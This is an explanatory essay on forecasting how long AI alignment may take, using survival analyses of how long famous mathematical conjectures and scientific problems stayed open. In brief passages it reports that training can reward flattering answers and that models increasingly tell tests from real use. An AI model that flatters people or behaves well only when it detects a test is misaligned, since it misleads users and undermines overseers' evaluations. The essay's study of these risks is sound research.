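# How long hard problems take to solve, and what that says about AI alignment

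## The question and the terms it needs

Some well-known problems in mathematics and science took a few years to solve, and others stayed open for centuries. Several researchers have collected the dates when people posed and solved such problems to find out how long a hard problem usually takes. AI alignment, the task of making advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend, is also an open problem, and some writers estimate how long it will take to solve based on how long earlier problems took.

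A mathematical conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have proposed but not yet proved or disproved. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), Asya Bergal estimated for the research group AI Impacts that roughly half of notable conjectures are still open 100 years after someone first proposes them. Should we expect AI alignment to take that long?

Bergal claims only that the figure may help with a first guess, to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI are similar to problems in mathematics. For alignment to be similar, it would need a clear statement and a test of success that experts accept, as a conjecture has, since otherwise nobody could say when it had been solved. It would also have to be about as hard as the conjectures on the list, which people may remember partly because they were hard, and to receive comparable effort each year. If these conditions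 fail, the estimate could be too short or too long. Alignment might take longer than a conjecture if it lacks a precise statement, or much less time if it attracts thousands of researchers and AI assistants.

### Alignment and interpretability

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Developers train the network instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A training procedure runs the network on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights each time, so that the outputs improve by some measure. What the network learns may differ from what the developers wanted. If people rate a chatbot's answers during training and tend to rate flattering answers higher, then training strengthens flattery along with accuracy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and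 colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to act against people's intentions, values or norms. Alignment is the work of preventing this by making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. That last condition is hard to meet because people can correct a system only while they can tell its good work from its bad work.

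Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but titled an essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The two opinions are compatible because people can still check much of what current models do. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes a related point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

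Interpretability is research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight in it, but they cannot tell from the numbers alone what the network has learned or why it gives a particular answer. Researchers look for the parts of the network that correspond to recognisable concepts or steps of reasoning, then change those parts to see whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Understanding how hard alignment is*, an essay on research strategy, lists interpretability as one of three main strands of alignment research, alongside fundamental theory and using AI to supervise more capable AI. Part of its appeal is that a reliable view of the inside of a model would help where tests of behaviour fall short. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker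 evidence than it used to be.

### Why the time needed matters

A wait of a century would matter less if AI systems were not improving from month to month. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this improvement with the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which proposed the measure, put the best models at about 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that the figure had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

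AI itself probably accounts for part of this progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of research inside one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

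Alignment research may not speed up by the same amount. AI has gained most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and models did worse on some other tasks in the same METR update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much alignment research produces nothing as easy to check as a proof written in a suitable formal language, which a computer can verify.

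Governments have to act before anyone knows how long alignment will take. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. Even a rough estimate of the time alignment needs would help governments choose between acting early and waiting.

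### Measuring how long problems stay open

An estimate from past cases starts with a reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster compares the new one to. The choice of class can largely determine the estimate. A forecaster who puts alignment among famous conjectures starts from about a century, while one who puts it among large engineering projects starts from a different record. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Owen Cotton-Barratt points out that a research question needs an answer only once, and there may be no set of similarly difficult tasks to compare it with. Proofreading a page, by contrast, is much like proofreading any other, so past experience gives a good estimate. One of Cotton-Barratt's examples is writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to some versions of the alignment problem. Cotton-Barratt groups it with fusion power and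 the Goldbach conjecture as problems whose difficulty we don't know to within a factor of ten.

After choosing a class, the forecaster needs the time to solution for each case, which is the number of years between the first clear statement of the problem and its accepted solution. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) subtract the year a conjecture was stated from the year it was resolved, counting disproofs as well as proofs. A conjecture stated in 1900 and proved in 1975 has a time to solution of 75 years.

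A conjecture from 1950 that was still open when the data were collected in 2012 is harder to handle, because all anyone knew then was that its time to solution was at least 62 years. This is a still-open case, which statisticians call censored. Leaving such cases out would make problems look easier than they are, since the problems that take longest are the most likely to be missing.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty, because a study of cancer patients usually ends while some of the patients are still alive. They usually solve it by estimating a survival curve, which shows the share of patients still alive at each time after diagnosis. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the method. The same kind of curve can show the share of problems still unsolved each number of years after they were posed.

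The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate the curve, counts each open problem until its record ends. Suppose a list has five problems. Two took 10 and 30 years to solve, and the other three are still open after 20, 50 and 80 years.

1. Just before year 10, all five problems are open. One solution arrives, so the curve falls to 4/5, or 80%.
2. At year 20, the record of one open problem runs out. The curve does not move, but that problem no longer counts among those under observation.
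3. Just before year 30, three problems are left. One solution arrives, so the curve falls to 80% × 2/3, or about 53%.

The average over the two solved problems would have been 20 years, although on this estimate more than half of such problems last longer than 30. The method assumes that cases that leave the record early are as likely to be solved later as cases that stay in it.

How fast the curve falls depends on the solution rate, which is the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open. (Statisticians call it the hazard rate.) This rate can change over time. Clark and colleagues give medical examples: the risk of death is roughly constant for healthy people, rises for leukaemia patients and falls for patients recovering from surgery. The solution rate for a set of problems could fall because people solve the easy ones first, or rise because the field grows or gets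 better tools.

If the rate is constant, the process is memoryless, which means that a problem that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. The survival curve is then exponential. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a set of problems to be solved. With a constant rate, the half-life is the same no matter when you start measuring, so half of the remaining problems are solved in each successive half-life.

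If the rate is constant, all the other numbers can be calculated from it. At 0.01 a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette used in their simplest model, the share still unsolved after *t* years is e^(−0.01*t*), where e is about 2.718.

- The mean wait is 1 divided by the rate, so 1/0.01 = 100 years.
- The half-life is the value of *t* at which the share reaches one half. That is 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, or 100 × 0.693 = 69 years.
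- The chance of a solution in any ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. This is slightly less than ten times 1%, because a problem that falls in year three cannot fall again in year eight.

The mean is longer than the half-life because a minority of problems last a very long time and pull the average up. Hisano and Sornette's figure of about a century is a mean, and Bergal's is a half-life, so if both rates are constant, Bergal's figure describes slower progress.

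| | Mean wait of 100 years | Half-life of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rate per year | 0.0100 | 0.0069 |
| Mean wait | 100 years | 144 years |
| Half-life | 69 years | 100 years |
| Chance of solution within 10 years | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Chance of solution within 30 years | 26% | 19% |

If solving alignment were a memoryless process, a forecaster would not need to know when someone first stated the problem, because the years already spent would not affect the years remaining. But a memoryless process requires a constant rate of solution, which is a strong assumption, particularly now that AI has begun to solve open problems. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes two occasions when a model solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on.

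### Three meanings of difficulty

Someone who calls alignment difficult may mean that it will take many years, that it will take a lot of work, or that it is unlikely to be finished by a certain date. A problem can be difficult in one of these ways and not in another.

Calendar time is the easiest to measure, since it requires only two dates, but it depends on how many people were working on a problem as well as how hard the problem was. Hisano and Sornette use world population as a rough proxy for the number of mathematicians, and estimate that it grew about 1.8% a year. At that rate, fifty years of mathematics in the twentieth century contain about six times as much work as the same fifty years of the nineteenth. They think the proxy probably understates the number of mathematicians.

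The second meaning is the work itself. Cotton-Barratt defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of resources at which it goes from unsolved to completely solved. One possible unit is the person-year, the work of one person for one year. A problem that needs 1,000 person-years would occupy ten people for a century, or 200 people for five years if they could divide the work perfectly, which they usually can't. Hours of work also don't all count equally. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu models a researcher who divides a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality, where success comes only from effort on the good ones. After a failure, the researcher can't tell whether the problem is hard or the idea was bad, and the same would be true after ten years of failed work on alignment.

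The third quantity is the chance of success before a given date, which the average wait does not determine. Suppose every problem in one class has a constant solution rate of 0.01 a year. In a second class, half of the problems take 5 years and half take 195, and nobody can tell in advance which are which. The mean wait is 100 years in both classes, but the chance of a solution within ten years is 9.5% in the first and 50% in the second. The chance of success by a given date is also defined for a problem that may be impossible, which might have no mean wait.

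AI assistance could change these quantities in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment would take 20 years at today's pace of research, and that AI systems too powerful to correct would arrive in 15. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, alignment takes 10 years and the powerful systems arrive in seven and a half. The calendar wait halves and the amount of work stays the same, but the solution still comes too late.

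## How long famous mathematical conjectures stayed open

Mathematical conjectures are easier to time than most hard problems, since both the statement and the proof usually have a date. A blog post, *The Greatest Unsolved Problems* (2011), gives dates for two of the best known. Pierre de Fermat stated his Last Theorem in 1637, and the proof came 358 years later, in 1995. The four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, took 124 years to prove, from 1852 to 1976.

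Two famous cases don't show how long a conjecture typically stays open. Arbesman and Courtland looked for a typical time in a list of 18 problems in 2010, Hisano and Sornette in a list of 144 in 2012, and AI Impacts in a list it began in 2014 and updated in 2020.

### From 18 solved problems to lists with open ones

Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland published their estimate in the magazine New Scientist in December 2010. According to Hisano and Sornette, Arbesman and Courtland took 18 solved mathematical problems and calculated the share that had been solved within any given number of years. They used the result to forecast when P versus NP would be solved. P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

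Readers argued about the method on the magazine's website, and one objected that it looked only at solved problems. In February 2011 New Scientist printed a criticism by D. Bolton, who argued that the distribution of past waits is a guide to future ones only if the process stays the same. The process has changed, because there are now far more mathematicians than a century ago, and they have computers and more theorems to work with.

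Bolton's objection is hard to answer. The Kaplan–Meier method is the standard remedy for the complaint about solved problems, and it can change the average considerably. Suppose mathematicians solved three conjectures after 20, 60 and 150 years, and two others are still open after 40 and 100 years. The solved conjectures took 77 years on average, but that figure ignores the 140 years the other two have spent open. The Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of conjectures still unsolved, falls to 4/5, or 0.80, at year 20. Only three conjectures are still under observation at year 60, so the next solution lowers the curve to 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53. The last solution lowers it to 0 at year 150. The area under the curve gives an average of 100 years.

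The area under a survival curve equals the mean wait. Here it is 20 years at a height of 1, 40 years at 0.80 and 90 years at 0.53, which adds up to 100 years. If we assume a constant solution rate, we can estimate the mean more quickly by dividing the number of solutions by the total years the five conjectures spent open. Three solutions in 370 years is a rate of 0.0081 a year, or a mean wait of 123 years. Five cases are too few for either estimate to be reliable, but both are well above the 77-year average for the solved conjectures alone.

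A Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero whenever the longest record on the list ends in a solution, so the drop to zero at year 150 doesn't mean that every conjecture is solved within 150 years. The curve in the AI Impacts study reached zero for the same reason.

Hisano and Sornette addressed both objections. They took Wikipedia's "List of conjectures", which then had about 160 entries, and looked for the original source of each statement and solution. They couldn't establish the dates for 16 entries, which left 144 conjectures. Of these, 60 had been solved by January 2012 and 84 were still open. They concede that nobody can show the list is representative, but think that using the available data is better than doing nothing.

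The paper plotted one survival curve for how long the solved conjectures had stayed open and another for the ages of the unsolved ones in 2012, rather than using the Kaplan–Meier method. In a steady process, the number of open conjectures of a given age is proportional to the share of all conjectures that last at least that long. The two curves then coincide only if a conjecture's chance of being solved each year doesn't depend on its age, so comparing them tests whether that is true.

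Hisano and Sornette estimated the rate by simulating lists of conjectures. They generated a date when each conjecture was posed and drew a random time to solution from an assumed distribution. They then adjusted the distribution until the simulated lists resembled the real one, including its ratio of solved to open conjectures. The best match among memoryless distributions had a solution rate of 0.01 a year.

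The AI Impacts study, which Bergal wrote up, also took its conjectures from Wikipedia. The group recorded the dates in 2014 and returned to the same list in 2020 to update any status that had changed. It then drew a Kaplan–Meier curve and fitted an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. The fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero there and the spreadsheet function uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero. Bergal judges that this point fits the exponential reasonably well anyway, and the fitted curve leaves only about 1% of conjectures open after 750 years.

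The spreadsheet function also gives every point on the curve the same weight, even though the points at the far end depend on very few conjectures. Bergal warns that with so little data there, it is particularly easy to make errors.

### Both results in the same unit

Bergal's result is a half-life of 117 years and Hisano and Sornette's is a mean of a century, so they differ greatly, although people round Bergal's down and quote both as "about 100 years". If both solution rates are constant, the two results convert as follows.

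| | Rate of 0.01 a year (Hisano and Sornette) | Half-life of 117 years (Bergal) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rate per year | 0.0100 | 0.0059 |
| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
| Mean wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Solved within 10 years | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Solved within 30 years | 26% | 16% |
| Still open after 100 years | 37% | 55% |

The waits in Bergal's study are about 70% longer than those in Hisano and Sornette's, whichever unit is used. Chance could explain part of the gap. If the solution rate is constant, an estimate from the 42 solved cases that Hisano and Sornette ultimately fitted should usually fall within about 30% of the true rate, and Bergal's rate is 41% below theirs. But both lists came from Wikipedia within a few years of each other and probably share many conjectures, so their errors should be partly correlated, and chance should explain less of the gap than it would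 for independent lists. The difference in method probably matters more than chance.

A forecaster who wants a base rate from these studies has to choose one or use a range. The range is roughly a 6% to 10% chance of a solution within ten years, assuming that the solution rate is constant and the lists are sound. Hisano and Sornette doubt that the lists are sound and can't confirm that the rate is constant.

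### Growth in the number of conjectures

Hisano and Sornette worry mainly that mathematicians pose more conjectures every decade. When they plotted the year each solved conjecture was posed against the year it was solved, the points clustered towards the present. Between 1850 and 2000 the number of conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. World population, their proxy for the number of mathematicians, grew at a similar rate, so they suppose that each mathematician poses about as many conjectures a year as before.

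Because the number of conjectures posed each year has grown, long waits will be rare among solved conjectures even if most conjectures take a very long time to solve. A conjecture solved in 2000 after 100 years must date from 1900, and at 2% annual growth mathematicians posed only 14% as many conjectures in 1900 as in 2000. One solved after 200 years must date from 1800, when the figure was under 2%.

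Hisano and Sornette put this in a formula. Let *f*(*τ*) be the true distribution of waits, where *τ* is the number of years between statement and solution, and let *a* be the growth rate of new conjectures. The distribution among the solved conjectures on a list is then

*P*(*τ*) = *C* e^(−*aτ*) *f*(*τ*)

where *C* is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. The factor e^(−*aτ*) shrinks the long waits. With *a* at 0.02, the observed waits thin out by at least 2% for every extra year, however slowly the true distribution falls. Hisano and Sornette call this limit an exponential bound.

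If the true solution rate is 0.01 a year, the mean time to a solution is 100 years. But the observed waits fall off at 0.01 plus 0.02, or 0.03 a year, so the solved conjectures on the list will have taken 33 years on average. Anyone who averages only solved problems, as one might when following Arbesman and Courtland's approach, could underestimate the mean by a factor of three from this effect alone.

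Hisano and Sornette's own estimate also depends directly on the growth rate. In a model with a constant solution rate and constant growth, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at the solution rate divided by the growth rate. This is because mathematicians solve a fixed fraction of the open conjectures each year, and the number open was smaller in every earlier year, so the solutions so far add up to a fixed multiple of the number open today. The data they fitted had 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones, a ratio of 0.525. Multiplying this by the growth rate of 0.02 gives a solution rate of 0.0105, almost exactly their result.

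The result depends heavily on which conjectures are counted and how fast new ones are assumed to appear. The same arithmetic applied to the full list of 60 solved and 84 open conjectures gives a rate of 0.014 per year and a mean wait of 70 years. If new conjectures had grown by 3% a year instead of 2%, the 42 solved and 80 open conjectures would give a mean wait of about 63 years. Hisano and Sornette measured the growth rate from the same Wikipedia list, so it reflects the interests of Wikipedia's editors as well as the output of mathematicians.

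AI Impacts' Kaplan–Meier curve avoids this problem. It compares each conjecture only with others of the same age, so it doesn't matter how many conjectures mathematicians posed in each decade. But Bolton's objection still applies. If mathematicians have become faster at solving conjectures, then a conjecture from 1970 that was still open in its twentieth year was more likely to be solved that year than one from 1850, and the curve mixes the two rates. The resulting half-life is an average over several centuries and may be too long for a problem posed today.

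It is unclear from Hisano and Sornette's data whether mathematicians have become faster at solving conjectures. In their simulations, Hisano and Sornette assume a constant solution rate, which would make sense if the number of open conjectures grew in step with the number of mathematicians, so that each conjecture kept getting the same attention. At a constant rate, the total number of solutions should eventually grow at the same pace as the number of new conjectures, but in their counts solutions grew by about 3.5% a year and new conjectures by 2%. The solution rate may have risen, or Wikipedia's editors may be quick to add a conjecture once someone has solved it. Hisano and Sornette don't choose between these explanations. They think that detecting a rise in productivity would require a more realistic model of how many conjectures appear each year, since population growth over the last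 few centuries was far from steady.

### Missing short waits

Hisano and Sornette found that the curve for the open conjectures lay above the exponential bound, which shouldn't be possible for a complete list. A survival curve shows shares of the total, so it sits too high if the shorter waits are missing. They concluded that many conjectures with waits between a few years and a few decades had never been added to Wikipedia.

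Hisano and Sornette discarded every wait of less than 20 years, hoping that the list was closer to complete above that threshold. This left the 42 solved and 80 open conjectures. Both curves then lay on the bound, except at the four longest waits, and raising the threshold further made little difference. They took the true distribution to be roughly exponential for long waits because the two curves coincided.

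In their blog post *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton and Regan (2019) misread this step of the study. They took the better fit to mean that longer-lived conjectures are solved at a rate of 0.02 a year, which would cut the mean wait to 50 years. The line at 0.02 is the bound, which comes from the growth in new conjectures. Hisano and Sornette's estimate of the solution rate is still 0.01 a year.

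The list was missing many younger conjectures. The 20-year threshold removed only 4 open conjectures and 18 solved ones. With a solution rate of 0.01 and growth of 2%, a list with 80 open conjectures older than 20 years should also have about 66 younger open ones and about 35 that were solved within 20 years. The shortfall is much larger for open conjectures, probably because a conjecture from 1995 or 2000 had not had time to become famous by 2012 unless someone had solved it.

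About half a dozen solved conjectures took far longer than the model predicts. Lipton and Regan mention two, Fermat's Last Theorem and the honeycomb conjecture. At a solution rate of 0.01 a year, a conjecture has about a 3% chance of staying open as long as Fermat's did. The honeycomb conjecture holds that a grid of regular hexagons divides a flat surface into equal areas with the least total boundary. It dates from 36 BCE or earlier, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. Under the same model, the chance of a conjecture staying open for 2,000 years is about two in a billion.

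One could conclude that the solution rate isn't constant, or that it makes no sense to count from antiquity, when hardly anyone was working on the problem and the methods of the eventual proof didn't exist. AI Impacts' longest case is 750 years, so its list either lacks the honeycomb conjecture or dates it from a much later statement. The choice of starting date can change how long a single conjecture counts as open by more than a thousand years. The starting date for alignment is at least as debatable, since people worried about controlling intelligent machines long before they had neural networks to study.

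### The undecided shape of the distribution

A constant solution rate was only one of the assumptions that Hisano and Sornette tried. They simulated lists with three other distributions as well:

- In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the waits follow a bell curve. Most waits are moderate, and a few are very long.
- An inverse Gaussian distribution describes how long a quantity that drifts upwards with random setbacks takes to reach a fixed level. It would suit a problem that falls once enough progress has accumulated.
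- A Burr type III distribution has a tail that follows a power law. The longer a problem has already stayed open, the lower its chance of a solution in the next year.

All four distributions matched the real list about equally well. Those whose tails behave like an exponential did slightly better than the power law, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Hisano and Sornette write that the dataset is so small that it is nearly impossible to tell which distribution is right. They kept the exponential because it is the simplest.

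The four curves lead to very different forecasts. The figures below follow from the parameters Hisano and Sornette report for each best fit.

| Distribution | Fitted parameters | Half-life | Mean wait | Solved within 10 years | Still open after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | rate 0.01 | 69 years | 100 years | 9.5% | 14% |
| Lognormal | log-mean 4.2, standard deviation 1.2 | 67 years | 137 years | 6% | 18% |
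| Inverse Gaussian | mean 72.25, shape 170 | 60 years | 72 years | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Burr type III | *c* = 0.5, *d* = 3 | 15 years | infinite | 44% | 19% |

The mean in the last row is infinite because the distribution's tail is so long that a few enormous waits outweigh all the others. The average over a sample keeps growing as the sample gets larger. Half of the conjectures would still be settled within 15 years.

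Curves this different can fit the same data mostly because they differ where the data are missing. On the Burr curve, mathematicians solve 55% of conjectures in the first 20 years, but Hisano and Sornette had discarded every wait shorter than that. The remaining data could not show whether most conjectures were solved quickly and never became famous, or whether hardly any were solved in the first decade.

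Depending on the curve fitted to the same 144 conjectures, the estimated chance of a solution within the first ten years ranges from practically zero to 44%. This is unfortunate for anyone interested in alignment, because the next ten or twenty years matter most there. Without the Burr curve, the half-life estimates agree more closely, at 60 to 69 years, but the first-decade estimates do not.

Lipton and Regan think a memoryless solution rate, one that doesn't change with a conjecture's age, conflicts with a general argument that things which have already lasted a long time should be expected to last longer. That argument doesn't depend on this dataset.

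Hisano and Sornette write in their abstract that there is too little data, and too much change over time, "to allow for a meaningful conclusion". They also report a solution rate of 0.01 a year and a mean wait of 100 years, but claim only that they "cannot really reject" the simplest model. Failing to reject a model is weak support for it when the data are too thin to reject its rivals either. They had set out to revisit the forecast for P versus NP, which requires a number, and they offer 0.01 "if we have to make a best guess". Later writers who quote the 100-year figure as a finding have usually dropped that condition.

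Hisano and Sornette (2013) published the journal version, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*, in *The Mathematical Intelligencer*. Its abstract repeats the estimated rate of 0.01, the mean wait of 100 years and the warning.

### Which conjectures become famous

Mathematicians state hundreds of new conjectures in research papers every month, but very few ever get an encyclopedia entry. Bergal's main result is conditional on a problem "being remembered as a notable conjecture", and the study lists several ways this selection could distort the measured waits, some lengthening them and others shortening them.

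- People may remember an old conjecture more readily if someone has solved it. A minor question from 1850 that is still open may have dropped out of the literature, while one that a mathematician settled in 1900 survives as a theorem. The list then lacks old open cases, and the half-life comes out too short.
- People may also remember very recent solutions better. Since mathematicians pose more conjectures now than they used to, recent solutions include many young conjectures with short waits, and again the half-life comes out too short.
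- Conjectures that were especially hard to solve may be more notable for that reason. This makes the half-life too long as an estimate for conjectures in general.

The last effect could easily be the largest. Imagine that mathematicians pose 1,000 conjectures and solve 900 of them within five years, before any becomes well known. Each of the other 100 has a 1% chance of being solved each year, and they gradually become famous. The mean wait on a list of famous conjectures would be about a century, although the half-life for all 1,000 is less than five years. Hisano and Sornette suspect that only conjectures that resisted repeated attempts or played a distinguished role in mathematics end up on such lists.

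A related distortion comes from counting the years before a conjecture became famous. If a conjecture has to stay open for 30 years before anyone considers it famous, no conjecture on the list can have been solved in less than 30 years. The Kaplan–Meier method still counts those 30 years as time in which a solution might have come and didn't, which lowers the estimated solution rate. Medical researchers avoid the equivalent mistake by counting each patient's time only from the day they join a study. AI Impacts could do the same by taking the conjectures on its list that were open in 2014 and counting how many had been solved by 2020. Bergal's curve pools those six years with the preceding centuries.

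Alignment is well known mainly because of what might happen if nobody solves it. Generations of failed attempts have not yet given it the kind of reputation for difficulty that they gave Fermat's Last Theorem. Because people noticed alignment for its importance, it could turn out to be easier than the average famous conjecture. It could also be harder, and these lists don't show which is more likely.

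### Lists that someone fixed in advance

The cleanest way to avoid selecting problems by their outcome is to use a list made before the outcomes were known. David Hilbert published such a list in 1900, with 23 problems for the new century. *The Greatest Unsolved Problems* counted five of them as unresolved, based on their status on Wikipedia in February 2011.

Five of Hilbert's 23 problems, or 22%, were still open after 111 years. At Hisano and Sornette's rate, about a third would have remained open, or seven or eight problems, which is close enough to five that chance could explain the difference. At Bergal's half-life, about twelve would have remained open, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. Taken at face value, these figures imply a half-life of about 50 years for Hilbert's list.

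Hilbert's 1900 list is an imperfect guide to how long conjectures stay open. Some of his problems were broad programmes with no agreed test of completion, so the number resolved depends on the criteria used. Several were older than the list, so measuring from 1900 understates how long they were open. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, dates from 1859. Hilbert's reputation also drew talented people to these problems, which probably shortened the waits. This may make the list a better comparison for alignment than an ordinary list of conjectures, because alignment also attracts deliberate effort and money.

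More recent lists also have the advantage of a fixed membership, but little time has passed since people compiled them. In *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival*, Sempere (2022) took Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics as of 1 November 2022, estimated when each one was posed, and explained each removal, producing a dataset of 206 conjectures. Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice* plans to wait a few years and then compare the conjectures solved by then with the predictions of a simple rule that uses only a conjecture's age.

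Sempere fixed the list beforehand, so no conjecture can get onto it by being solved. Over five years, a rate of 0.01 a year would produce about ten solutions among 206 conjectures, and Bergal's rate would produce about six, so a count of eight would fit either. Famous conjectures are solved so rarely that, even with a list longer than Hisano and Sornette's, it takes a decade or more to distinguish two estimates that differ by 70%.

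The question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* on the prediction market Manifold refers to the 129 open entries in Wikipedia's "List of conjectures" on 1 August 2025. Hisano and Sornette used the same page in January 2012 and found 84 open conjectures that they could date. Even if all 16 entries they discarded were also open, the number of open entries rose by at least 29 in under 14 years. Some of the additions may be new conjectures, and others may be old ones that editors had not yet listed. Studies that use the page a decade apart therefore cover somewhat different sets of conjectures.

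The largest collection by far is the database of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the status of its 1,221 problems. On 17 October 2026, the database listed 576 as resolved. Mathematicians or their software had proved 336 of these, disproved 139 and settled 101 in some other way. The other 645 were open or otherwise unresolved. The database includes a problem because Erdős posed it, regardless of what happened afterwards, so it should be less biased towards hard or recently solved problems than Wikipedia is.

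These counts show how many problems have each status, but not when each problem was posed and solved, which a survival curve needs. The dates in Willems are when volunteers updated the database. The counts still limit how fast the problems could have been solved. Erdős died in 1996, so every problem was at least 30 years old, and 53% were unresolved. If the solution rate was the same for every problem and every year, it was at most about 0.021 per year, a half-life of at least 32 years. Erdős problems range from deep questions to small puzzles that few people ever tried, yet even this mixed collection rules out a typical wait of only a few years.

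The time a conjecture stays open is an unreliable measure of its difficulty, because a long wait may reflect lack of interest as much as difficulty. Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 353 open Erdős problems, and *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that it solved nine of them without human help. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years, so on a survival curve they would count as harder than a conjecture that took a large team 20 years of continuous work. The computing cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

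The mathematician Daniel Litt rejects time as a measure of difficulty for a similar reason. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he points out that the best students solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems in about an hour and a half, while a professional would often take longer, because professionals lack the same motivation and research allows many more methods than a contest does. Litt thinks the best way to judge difficulty is often to look at the finished proof, but an open problem doesn't have one. To adjust the waiting times for effort, a researcher would need to know how many people had worked on each conjecture and for how long, which none of these lists records.

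## Solution times in science and engineering

Nobody seems to have published a survival curve for open problems in physics, medicine or engineering, but several projects have gathered part of the data one would require.

In 2005 the journal Science marked its 125th anniversary with 125 open questions. The editors chose questions that scientists should "have a good shot at answering" within 25 years, or at least know how to approach. The list is fixed, like Hilbert's, so a count of the answers would be informative, even though the editors did not intend a forecast. By the end of 2026, scientists would have answered about 24 of the questions at Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 a year, and about 15 with Bergal's half-life. If a "good shot" means answering half of the questions within 25 years, they would have answered about 55.

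Nobody appears to have published such a count. It would be hard to make because the list includes questions like "How do planets form?" and "What is a species?", and experts could disagree for years about whether anyone has answered them.

Conservation scientists did revisit a similar list, of 100 priority questions from 2008. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) rated each question's relevance and counted the review articles about it. They did not assess whether anyone had answered the questions, and the number of reviews measures only how much attention each one received.

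Nobel Prize dates mostly show how long a discovery waited for recognition, rather than how long the problem took to solve. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2014) found that 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with about 60% after 1985. Treating the prize date as the date of the accepted solution would therefore make problems seem to take longer now, even if scientists solved them just as fast.

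The closest match comes from medicine. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983, that each announced a discovery with clear promise for treating or preventing disease. It tracked them all until October 2002, including those that came to nothing. By then 27 had led to a published randomised trial, 19 to a trial with a favourable result, and 5 to a licensed treatment. Doctors used only one of the five extensively.

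If the solution rate were constant, 5 licences from 101 discoveries in about 21 years would imply a half-life of almost 290 years. But the rate probably fell as discoveries aged, since those that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later.

Discoveries reached clinical testing about eight times as fast when an author worked in industry. Companies may have picked the most promising discoveries, so their money and staff may not explain the whole difference.

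The study measures how long candidate solutions take, rather than how long problems take to solve, and a disease may get its treatment from some other discovery. If the result carried over to alignment, the 5% would be closer to the chance that one promising technique ends up in use than to the chance that anyone solves the whole problem.

### Waiting for an instrument, a theory or a method

Without a proper dataset, comparisons between alignment and past science rest on individual cases. The cases below are hand-picked, famous and fairly easy to date, so their average would mean very little.

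| Case | What was missing | Start | End | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | an instrument | prediction, 1964 | detection, 2012 | 48 years |
| Gravitational waves | an instrument | prediction, 1916 | detection, 2015 | 99 years |
| Superconductivity | a theory | discovery, 1911 | explanation, 1957 | 46 years |
| High-temperature superconductivity | a theory | discovery, 1986 | open in 2005 | at least 19 years |
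| Protein structure prediction | a method | Anfinsen's Nobel lecture, 1972 | AlphaFold, 2020 | 48 years |
| Fusion power | a method | about 1955 | open in 2005 | at least 50 years |
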